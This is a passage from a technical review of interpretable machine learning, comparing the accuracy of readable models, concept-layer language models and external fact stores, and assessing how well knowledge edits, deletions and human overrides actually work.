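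Billa and colleagues tuned and tested 16 existing readable methods on 216 datasets, which took more than 700,000 training runs. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, the choice of method mattered a great deal. Explainable boosting machines did best, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Ordinary decision trees did worse, and linear models were near the bottom.

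On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, explainable boosting machines were only slightly ahead. The scores of the other methods, including optimal sparse trees, overlapped heavily, and only one simple method, naive Bayes, was clearly worse. This roughly fits the Rashomon argument that models with very different structures do about equally well.

The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't show how far a sparse tree falls behind CatBoost. If the additive model is about a point behind CatBoost and sparse trees are usually slightly behind the additive model, sparse trees probably lose a modest amount of accuracy on yes-or-no tasks. But the two studies used different datasets and measures, so their gaps can't simply be added. Billa and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, though most of the readable models in that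 comparison were additive.

Sparse trees can also be slow to train. Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly search for small models take significantly longer. The extra time is manageable for a hospital that trains a model once a year, but it may not be for a company that retrains thousands of models every night.

### Readable outputs without a readable model

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, came within 1.1 points of TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 comparisons. It counts as interpretable because each prediction comes from a weighted sum of the inputs. These results might suggest that readable models now lose almost no accuracy.

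The method first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training rows, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs, so a doctor could see exactly how much each finding added to a patient's score.

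But the weights differ for every patient, and an opaque network chose the 400 rows. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an input with zero weight may still have affected the result by changing which rows the network chose. Nobody can read all the rules before use, because the method creates a new one for each case.

In TICL³'s own tests on ten datasets, the full method was right 89.9% of the time, but the shared linear model, the only part people could check in advance, was right 76.1% of the time. This suggests that about 14 percentage points of accuracy depend on what people couldn't check in advance. A more flexible shared model, such as an additive one, would probably have lost less. Even so, TICL³ shows that a system can produce human-readable output with little loss of accuracy and still not provide knowledge people can inspect.

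### Language models with named concepts

Guide Labs compared language models with and without the readable concept layer. It trained both versions of two kinds of model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, as Steerling-8B does.

Guide Labs trained models of four to six sizes at each of four computing budgets and estimated the lowest loss (the average penalty per token) achievable at each budget. The readable models' budgets include the computation used by the concept layer.

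Guide Labs draws a broader conclusion than its experiments support. It concludes that the concept layer reduces accuracy by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of computing power. If so, the loss wouldn't grow as models get larger.

The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰. Together they span about a fiftyfold range, but the two groups overlap over only a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the study's largest budget. Guide Labs trained no version of it without the concept layer, so any estimate of the loss of accuracy at that size is an extrapolation from smaller models.

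The fitted curves aren't exactly parallel either. When the budget grows tenfold, the loss of the left-to-right models falls by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the models that fill in blanks, the figures are 11% and 15%. Taken literally, the curves imply that the gap narrows with scale and the concept models eventually reach a lower loss.

Guide Labs more plausibly explains that the smallest concept models do unusually badly, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look faster. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

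Guide Labs also used the small concept models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. The best forecast was 2.61, a simpler curve predicted about 2.25, and the actual loss was 2.72. The best forecast is impressive for such a large extrapolation. It shows that the performance of concept models is fairly predictable, but not how well an equally large model without concepts would have done.

The concept layer also restricts the network very little. The residual carries whatever the concepts miss, so the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer. The wider and narrower classes in the restricted-class argument are therefore almost the same, and any loss of accuracy comes from the extra demands of training.

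Guide Labs tested a real restriction by removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Even this version could use about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, so the loss in accuracy from predicting text with named concepts alone is unknown and could be much larger.

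Another of these small experiments supports the Rashomon argument. Guide Labs compared two schedules for replacing the model's own concept values with labels during training. The two models were about equally capable, but a judge rated how well the concepts matched their names at about 3.7 out of 5 for one and 2.6 for the other. Training can evidently make a network's concepts more readable without noticeably reducing its capability, at least at this size.

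### Steerling-8B against other models

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests. The six models that Guide Labs compares it with average 57.8% and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
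| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's score is therefore about 11% below the average of its peers, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. Guide Labs also says that Steerling-8B beats models trained with comparable computing power. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, which also used about twice as much computing power as Steerling-8B, scored 10 points higher than it. LLaDA is also the most similar to Steerling-8B in design, since both write by filling in blanks.

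Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on a single test, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 44.4% on GSM8K, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. On the other six tests it averaged 52.9%, behind LLaMA2's 54.0% and DeepSeek's 54.6%. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K before a second stage of training added more mathematics, so its lead probably reflects the training data more than the design.

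Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses are also unrelated to readability. Guide Labs blanked out too much of the text for much of the main training run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before recovering in the second stage. These comparisons show that a language model with a concept layer can be useful, but they can't isolate the layer's effect on accuracy. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same data without the layer. The six models compared with Steerling-8B also date from early 2025 or before, and are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

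### Facts in an external store

Moving facts out of a network and into a store that people can read seems to improve accuracy. Feldman and colleagues trained ordinary models and Co-LMLMs, which look facts up as they write, on the same Wikipedia text. They compared the models by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

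On 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, the Co-LMLM lowered perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 at 135 million parameters and from 14.0 to 10.5 at 360 million. The larger Co-LMLM also answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary model. The share of correct claims in the models' biographies rose from 10.0% to 34.2%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar gain with their earlier design. Their 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9% on the biography test, close to the 34.0% of LLaMA2 7B, which is about 18 times as large.

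The perplexity test favored the Co-LMLM. Its store came from the main English Wikipedia, which covers most of what Simple English Wikipedia says. The measure also leaves out the chance that the model fails to start a lookup at the right moment. Feldman and colleagues calculated a pessimistic version that includes this, and the Co-LMLM still scored better. With the Wikipedia store, however, it did poorly on general web pages, and improved only when the store also covered the web.

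A more serious problem is that the ordinary model had to answer from memory while the Co-LMLM could look things up. The restricted-class argument doesn't apply here, because the readable system has a store that the ordinary model lacks. The same problem affects Feldman and colleagues' most striking comparison, in which a Co-LMLM with 360 million parameters scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. That test was designed to measure how well models answer from memory.

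Feldman and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they gave the ordinary model four Wikipedia passages with each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with 360 million parameters, trained on web pages and Wikipedia. PopQA contains questions about little-known subjects, and T-REx contains factual statements for the model to complete.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
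|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Access to text explains much of the Co-LMLM's original advantage. When the ordinary model is given passages, it beats the plain Co-LMLM on two of the four tests and loses on the other two. When both models get passages, the Co-LMLM is ahead on three tests and ties on T-REx, although it also still has its own store. An editable store evidently doesn't make a small model worse at facts, and it seems especially useful for obscure ones.

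Zhao and colleagues' own comparison with retrieval is harder to interpret because their baseline's scores before retrieval are identical to those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different text.

A model that stores fewer facts might also understand language less well. Feldman and colleagues checked this with five tests of common sense and simple science, on which guessing averages 30.7%. Co-LMLM and the ordinary model scored almost the same at 135 million parameters, and again at 360 million when trained on web pages. When trained only on Wikipedia, the larger Co-LMLM scored 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%, so storing fewer facts may lower scores slightly when training data is limited.

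The loss of accuracy is much larger if the store is unavailable. Without lookups, the Co-LMLM trained on web pages answered 9.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, half as many as the ordinary model.

All of these models are small. Steerling-8B has about 22 times as many parameters as the largest Co-LMLM, and the biggest open-weight models, with a trillion or more parameters, are nearly 3,000 times as large. Larger networks can memorise more, so a store may help them less. SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 45.1% on TriviaQA without looking anything up, ahead of the plain Co-LMLM's 36.9%. But it scored only 24.0% on PopQA and 2.1% on SimpleQA Verified, so the store's advantage on rare facts may last longer as models grow. Feldman and colleagues describe their experiments as modest in scale and leave larger models to future work.

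### When the test data share the flaw

Even a fair comparison can favor the wrong model. Benchmarks for tabular data usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so any flaw in how people collected the data appears in both.

In the pneumonia study, this could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die under intensive care but 20% would die if sent home. One model, trained on hospital records, predicts a 5% risk of death for them. The other predicts 20% because a doctor edited it. The table shows each model's average penalty on asthmatics, where lower is better. All the numbers are invented.

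| Model | Tested on hospital records | Tested on patients sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, predicts 5% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Edited, predicts 20% | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Tests like the one on hospital records may overstate how much accuracy readable models lose, because a more flexible model can pick up more of the accidental patterns in a dataset. Nobody knows by how much, since measuring this would require outcomes from the setting where people will use the model.

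Billa and colleagues tested their models on data that differed from the training data. For yes-or-no tasks, they changed the proportion of positive cases. For tasks that predicted a quantity, they tested on a range of values missing from training. Neither change would have exposed the asthma pattern, because every patient in the test would still have received hospital care.

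## Whether a correction does what the person meant

A benchmark score averages over many cases, so it barely changes when someone corrects a single fact. To find out whether the correction worked, people have to ask the system about that fact, whatever depends on it, and things that should have stayed the same.

### Three measures of an edit

Let f be the system before an edit and f′ the system afterwards. Three rates describe the result:

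- *Edit success* is the share of edits after which f′ gives the new answer to the question used to make the edit.
- *Generalisation* is the share of related questions that f′ now answers correctly, including rewordings and questions about facts that follow from the new one.
- *Locality* is the share of unrelated questions u for which f′(u) = f(u), so the answer is the same as before.

Many published tests of generalisation include only rewordings, which are the easier part.

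In an invented example, Maria Lund runs a company called Halden Foods, and someone edits an AI system so that it outputs David Osei as the company's head instead.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Halden Foods? | Lund | Osei |
| Who is Halden's chief executive? | Lund | Osei |
| Which company does Osei run? | None | Halden Foods |
| Where was the head of Halden Foods born? | Bergen | Accra |
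| Does Lund run Halden Foods? | Yes | No |
| Where is Halden Foods based? | Oslo | Oslo |
| Where was Lund born? | Bergen | Bergen |
| Who runs its rival, Norvik Foods? | Ek | Ek |
| Who ran Halden Foods in 2019? | Lund | Lund |

The first question tests edit success, the next four test generalisation and the last four test locality. If the edited system correctly answers the first question, two of the next four and three of the last four, it scores 100% for edit success, 50% for generalisation and 75% for locality.

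The last row depends on what the person meant. The answer for 2019 should stay the same if Lund retired last week, but it should change if the old entry was a mistake and Lund never ran the company. The instruction "Osei runs Halden Foods" is identical in both cases, so no editing method could get both right from that sentence alone.

The RippleEdits benchmark measures how an edit affects related facts, using six kinds of question listed in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Some questions use another name for the subject or combine the new fact with a second one. Others check that the edit left the subject's other facts unchanged.

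### Why early scores for weight editing were too high

Early tests suggested that editing a network's weights worked about 96% of the time. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, checked this with 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering tests. They used six editing methods to correct the model Llama-2-7B on questions it had got wrong, then marked its new answers as they would any other system's. On average, only 38.5% of the edits succeeded.

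Across three models, the six methods had an average success rate of 38.9% on the original questions and 35.1% on rewordings. Results varied widely by method. GRACE, which keeps corrections in an added module, succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 55.2% for MEMIT, 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a restricted form of fine-tuning.

Much of the gap comes from *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts all the words of the answer in a single pass, with the correct preceding words already in its input (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model predicts "Juan" as the first word. The test still gives it "Horacio" when it predicts the second word, so one mistake can't lead to another.

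The early tests were also lenient because they used the same prompt for the edit and the test, gave credit for matching part of the answer, and cut the output off at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time in a smaller experiment on Llama-3-8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
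|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add ordinary task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Stop supplying the correct words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Mark the answer as a whole | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change made the biggest difference because edited models often kept writing after they gave the right answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model wrote "April 1st", as intended, but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting the output after two words had hidden this mistake.

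### Whether the model uses the new fact

A model can also give the new answer without treating it as true. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used each of nine methods to make 2,000 edits, such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then asked the edited models to complete negated sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one dataset, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of plain sentences and 69.4% of negated ones, where that answer contradicts the edit.

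Liu and colleagues conclude that editing mostly links a name to a word, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means, but the evidence is mixed. On another dataset, the same editing method produced the new answer for only 6.2% of negated sentences. Language models may also handle "is not" badly for facts they learned in ordinary training, in which case editing is only part of the cause.

After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer, but in a true-or-false test it labelled only 37.3% of the same statements true.

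Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found a similar gap when they offered the old and new answers as options in a multiple-choice question. After 1,000 edits with a method called RLEdit, Llama-3-8B wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it from the list only 41.9% of the time. The unedited model chose it 33.7% of the time. With UltraEdit, another editing method, the edited model wrote the new answer 58.5% of the time and chose it 37.3% of the time.

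AlphaEdit did not fail this way, scoring 78.0% and 79.4%, so not all weight editing has this problem. But AlphaEdit disturbed unrelated facts more than the other two methods did, and the model's general abilities declined as AlphaEdit's edits accumulated.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the 1,000 new answers with false ones, then edited the model again to restore them. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the restored answers 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first edit. So an administrator who enters the wrong successor at Halden Foods and then corrects the name may end up with a worse model than one who enters the right name the first time.

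### Thousands of edits in a row

Companies often change their heads, so a useful method has to keep working after many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to 9.3%, and ROME and MEMIT both ended below 1%. Average locality was 21.3%, and most of that came from GRACE, which had perfect locality but never got more than 2.2% of its edits right. An editor that changes almost nothing will always have good locality, so the three measures have to be read together.

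Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing methods on a more realistic stream of edits, built from over 500,000 changes to the public database Wikidata between February and July 2024. ROME and MEMIT failed within the first few hundred edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights did better than the specialised editors, especially when the researchers merged each new set of weights with the earlier ones.

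Newer editors keep working far longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, attribute this to a step that rescales each correction. The editor works out how the model's internal values need to change, subtracts the running average of such changes so far and divides by their spread. Subtracting the average removes what the corrections have in common, so each update mostly concerns its own fact and interferes less with the others. Without this step, their editor left Mistral-7B no better at the edited questions than before any edits.

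After 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, their method scored 72.4% on edit success, 66.9% on rewordings and 53.8% on locality. This is strong evidence that long sequences of edits need not destroy a model. However, the unedited model scored only 38.9% on locality, so locality here evidently measures how often the model answers other questions correctly, not how often its answers to them stay the same.

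The success figure may also be too high, because tests of these editors have often used teacher forcing. Gu and colleagues tested UltraEdit, the method that Ma and colleagues refined, and it scored 89.9% with teacher forcing and 58.5% without it.

Ma and colleagues also applied edits in groups of 100. A person correcting errors as they come up would make one edit at a time, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that most existing methods perform poorly after 6,000 single edits. RLEdit, one of the methods that work well with grouped edits, was less effective when edits were made singly.

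### Ripple effects

The effects of an edit on other facts are called *ripple effects*, and they can be wanted or unwanted. If a model is edited to say that Osei now runs Halden Foods, its answer about where the company's head was born should change, but its answer about where the company is based should not. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds for five weight editors on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did, but the model went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same.

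Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that single edits did little harm. The results probably differ because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Yang and colleagues might change whom the photographer Grete Stern married and then ask when a London clock tower was built. Huang and colleagues asked about facts close to the edit, where damage is more likely and a user is more likely to notice it.

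An edit can also damage answers on unrelated subjects. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an edit to a political fact that changes an answer about music. Before any edit, they scored pairs of facts by how closely the model's hidden states for the two facts point in the same direction. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this score and the size of the disturbance an edit caused was roughly 0.7 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They had picked pairs that covered a wide range of disturbances, which tends to raise a correlation, so the score might predict less well for an ordinary sample of facts. Someone making an edit can still use the score to choose which facts to check first.

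All of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that larger models handle ripple effects better, so the figures may understate how well corrections work in larger models.

### Changing entries in an outside store

Correcting a document or database entry doesn't change the model's weights, so most of these side effects cannot occur. Thede and colleagues put their Wikidata changes into a store of questions and answers, and added the two closest entries to each prompt. The models answered the stored questions almost perfectly and got 78.6% of the reworded questions right. They got 66.2% right when the questions were rephrased in the style of a character such as a pirate or detective. Scores on rewordings of older entries fell as the store gained similar entries.

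The store helped little with questions that combine two facts. One example asks, in effect, who makes the product that podcasts are named after. Answering it requires one entry linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the second entry. The software found both entries only 10% of the time, and even when it did, the models had trouble combining them.

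The same would happen with the birthplace of Halden's head. A current agent could search for the head first and then the birthplace, which should help, but the study used a single search.

### Deleting an entry

People sometimes want a fact gone and not replaced, for example because it is private. Raeesi and Roed studied this with an LMLM, the kind of model trained to look facts up in a database. For each fact, they asked the same question with the database in three states:

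1. The database is complete and lookups are on.
2. The fact is deleted, along with every entry that states it under another listed name, and lookups are on.
3. The same entries are deleted and lookups are off.

A right answer in the third state must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If an answer is right in the second state but not in the third, a lookup recovered it through another entry. The weights returned the deleted answer in only 0.11% of the 12,228 cases, so almost all the deleted answers that survived came from lookups.

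How much survived deletion depended on what else was in the database. Raeesi and Roed used the LMLM's own large database and twelve small ones about countries, politicians and sports. They built the small ones in four versions to make deletion harder in different ways.

| Database | Right before deletion (%) | Right after deletion, lookups on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The LMLM's own | about 46 | 0.7 |
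| One plain entry per fact | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under other names | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar entries with different answers | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Different entries with the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |

In the last version, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States left an entry for the seat of its government, and the lookup returned "Washington, D.C." from there. In the version with similar entries, the closest remaining entry was for the largest city, so the deletion changed the model's answer from the correct one to "New York City".

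The 13.6% figure for the last version understates how often answers survived deletion, because it includes questions about politicians, none of which the model could answer even before deletion. Without those questions, about 20% of the answers survived. The highest rate was 45.6%, for direct questions about countries.

However, the software returned the closest entry even when it fell below the usual similarity threshold. A system that returned "unknown" in those cases might let fewer answers through. With the full database, only four answers out of 600 survived, which also suggests that answers rarely survive unless a database has many overlapping entries.

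Rewording the question made much less difference than changing the database. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how completely a fact disappears depends mainly on the database's administrator. They suggest storing each fact once, with other names pointing to that record, or deleting every entry within some distance of the target. The second method would delete the entry for the seat of government, but it might also delete the one for the largest city. They tested one model, with 382 million parameters, and larger models might keep more in their weights.

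### Text in the prompt against facts in the weights

A store works only if the model follows the text it receives. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a passage to their multiple-choice questions. The passage supported the new answer, the model's old answer or a third one. The table shows the percentage of times Llama-3-8B chose the new answer.

| Passage supplied | Unedited model | After AlphaEdit |
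|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 |
| Supports the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| Supports the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 |

Supplying a passage worked better than editing the weights. Passages also strongly affected the edited model, which chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time when the passage supported the old one. If someone edits a model to say that Osei runs Halden Foods but leaves last year's annual report in its document store, the model could still give the name in the report.

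The unedited model wrote the passages supporting its own old answers, and a different language model wrote the rest. Each passage clearly supports one answer, whereas real documents are often vaguer, so the test makes the model more likely to follow the text. The standard instruction was to answer from memory, which makes the model less likely to follow it.

When given an irrelevant passage, the unedited model chose the new answer 17.6% of the time, about half as often as with no passage, so a search that returns the wrong document can be worse than no search.

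Instructions also change the rate. In the tests of coding agents described earlier, adding one sentence about which source had priority reversed most of the agents' choices between an outdated instruction file and the existing code. Agents also followed a rule about disclosing AI assistance far more often than a rule requiring them to stop work.

A correction also seems more likely to carry over to the facts that follow from it when it is put in the prompt than when it is edited into the weights. According to *Memory in Large Language Models*, weight editors scored below 50% in the original RippleEdits study and prompt-based methods did better. This is probably because a model that reads "Osei now runs Halden Foods" can reason from that sentence, whereas a change to the weights may affect only the questions that activate it.

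### Edits to rules, curves and concepts

Researchers have rarely applied the three measures to rules, curves or concepts, partly because much of the result follows from how these systems work.

| Place of the edit | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Certain wherever the rule decides the result | Reaches every conclusion the engine derives from it | Other rules may start or stop applying; rate not measured |
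| Curve in an additive model | Exact change in log odds | Reaches every case with that input; share of the effect left in related inputs not measured | Other curves stay the same |
| Concept value | Exact at the second stage | Applies to one case only | Correct values made predictions worse at some point in 91.2% of orders in one test |
| Network weights | About 39% for single edits | About 35% of rewordings; 62.5% of consequences on GPT-J | 64.7% of nearby facts lost on GPT-J |
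| Outside store | Almost 100% on stored questions | 78.6% of rewordings; little gain on two-step questions | Weights unchanged; effect on nearby lookups not measured |
| Text in the prompt | 88.5% in one test | Better than weight editing; no comparable rate | Not measured |

The figures come from different models and questions, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. "Certain" means only that an engine will apply a new rule exactly as written. The person may still have written the wrong rule.

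The table omits steering a language model through a concept because this changes what the model writes about, not which facts it states.

### Connected knowledge and clean removal

People want a knowledge base to predict well and to let them edit one fact without changing others, and these results suggest that the two conflict. Connections between facts help a system predict. For example, a network that represents the heads of companies in similar ways can apply what it has learned about a thousand of them to the next one. But when someone edits one fact, the change spreads along the same connections.

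As the deposit example showed, a weight edit partly changes any fact that overlaps with the edited one. That change is useful if the other fact is where the head of Halden was born, and harmful if it is who runs Norvik Foods. The overlap measures how similar the two facts are inside the network, not whether one follows from the other.

Huang and colleagues found signs of this. Intended changes spread better between facts that had become linked in training, and facts in crowded neighbourhoods were damaged more. These findings are correlations because the researchers didn't rearrange the facts to see what would happen.

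Separate database entries have the opposite problem. Changing one leaves the rest alone, but doesn't update the facts that follow from it. When several entries lead to the same answer, as in the hardest version of the deletion audit, removing one isn't enough to remove the answer.

Written rules let people trace the consequences of a correction, but they don't determine which statement to remove. Suppose a knowledge base says that Lund signed Halden's last annual report and that only a company's head signs its report. Together, these imply that Lund was the head at the time. If someone deletes the statement that Lund was the head, the engine will derive it again from the other two. Removing it permanently means giving up one of those two, and the request to delete doesn't specify which.

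The conflict may be less severe if a network's internal structure matches the relations between facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial sets of related facts. In the models that developed such a structure, editing one fact also corrected its reverse and other facts that depended on it. In the models that didn't, edits led to contradictions. Nobody has shown that a large model trained on ordinary text can have this structure throughout.

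Huang and colleagues also improved both kinds of ripple effect by at least 7.0% with a method that plans the new values for related facts together. So today's editors can still improve one kind without worsening the other.

### Versions, sources and permission to edit

Since edits can fail in ways that show up only later, people need to be able to undo them. This is easy for a rule, a curve or a database entry, because they can restore the old version. For weights, the experiment with restored answers shows that a second edit does not reliably undo the first. An organisation should keep a copy of the weights from before each round of edits, along with a list of the edits, so that it can restore the earlier weights and reapply the good edits.

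Each edit also needs a record of where the new fact came from and when it became true. The date would settle whether Lund still counts as the head of Halden Foods in 2019. The source would let a later maintainer check the change, which partly answers Clancey's objection that MYCIN's rules didn't include the reasons behind them. A database entry can store both, but if the edit changes a model's weights, someone has to keep them in a separate log because the weights have no field for them.

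The log can serve as a set of tests. Before releasing a new version, people can rerun the questions from every earlier edit and test the facts that a map like the one by Baser and colleagues marks as most at risk. Software can also reject an edit before making it, as Huang and colleagues' method does when its planned values no longer produce the intended answers.

The studies of editing barely cover who should be allowed to make changes. This mattered in the deletion audit, where the administrator's choice of what counted as the same fact determined how much of it survived. A sensible rule would require more approval for edits that affect more cases. A doctor can overrule a single score without anyone else's approval, but a change to the asthma curve affects every later patient with asthma and should need a second specialist to approve it.

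Permissions also have to cover the documents a system searches. Llama-3-8B followed a supporting passage 88.5% of the time, and it would have had no way to identify the passage's author. Anyone who can add a page to the searched documents can therefore change the system's answers, even without access to the model.

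## Whether people who can inspect and override get better results

A correction can work as its author intended and still make a system worse, because the author may be wrong. The case for letting people inspect and override a system assumes that they understand what they are shown, use that understanding to notice mistakes, and make overrides that improve results. Any of these can be true without the next. For example, a doctor might read an additive model's curves correctly but miss the asthma pattern, or notice the pattern but also overrule many correct predictions.

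Researchers have often claimed that explanations help people control, correct and check AI systems, but they have seldom tested it. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected over 100 publications on what explanations of AI should achieve. A test was included in 2 of the 11 that linked explanations to human control of a system, 3 of the 29 on finding and fixing errors, and none of the 13 on checking whether a system does what it should.

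### Understanding learned rules

Muggleton and colleagues define understanding in a way that researchers can measure. The comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S is

C(S, P) = the average accuracy with which people in S use P to classify new cases after studying it briefly.

This works like a school reading test, in which pupils answer questions about a passage. It measures what people can do with a program, whether or not they find it clear.

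In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who knew some logic and programming read four short programs. Each program defined a family relationship (grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor) under the name "p". The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob. The rules used the words "father" and "mother" for some students and the labels "q1" and "q2" for others.

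Students scored higher on average with the familiar words on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. Those who worked out that p meant "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7 on that program, compared with 3.08 for those who gave it a wrong name. Only 32 of the 78 got the name right, although the definition has just four rules. The definition refers to itself, which makes it harder to follow, and it also came last, when the students may have been tired.

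The second experiment tested Michie's strictest criterion, that a machine should teach people something they could not learn from the data alone. Another 43 students saw observations from an invented branch of chemistry and ten example pairs of substances that did or did not give off energy. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". Only one of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule themselves succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs, and 5.24 after reading the four rules that a program had learned from the examples. The remaining 21 students saw the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

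The improvement is large, but the starting score exaggerates it. Someone who guessed every answer would average about 3, so many students probably chose "don't know" before they saw the rules. The experiment shows that people can apply a good rule they couldn't have found, but because the learned rules were correct, it doesn't test whether people would recognise a bad one.

Even correct rules can do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players capture territories on islands. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is short: make a move that gives you two threats to win and leaves your opponent with none. The three-move rule builds on it and has seven parts.

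The main comparison included 58 people recruited online, after the researchers excluded those with unusually high or low starting scores. Everyone practised on example positions and learned which moves were right, and half also saw explanations based on the rules. On new positions, the explanations made people better at two-move wins and worse at three-move wins, and had no clear effect on one-move wins.

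Ai and colleagues conclude that a rule has to fit a "cognitive window", meaning that it must be short enough to learn and that applying it must take less effort than solving the problem without it. People seem to have remembered only part of the three-move rule, while one-move wins are easy to see without any rule. The limits of this window are uncertain because the groups were small and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

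### Noticing a model's mistakes

Baskar and colleagues treat a person's ability to refute an explanation as a sign that they understood it. They describe a system that judged a chest X-ray not to show Covid, partly because it gave a low probability to cloudy patches in the lungs. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation had missed such a patch in the upper right lung. The radiologist could point to the exact step that was wrong, as supporters of named concepts hope people will. But the radiologist was a specialist whose task was to assess the explanation, while people who use a system at work are usually trying to finish a different task.

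Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested such users in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions' rounded predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

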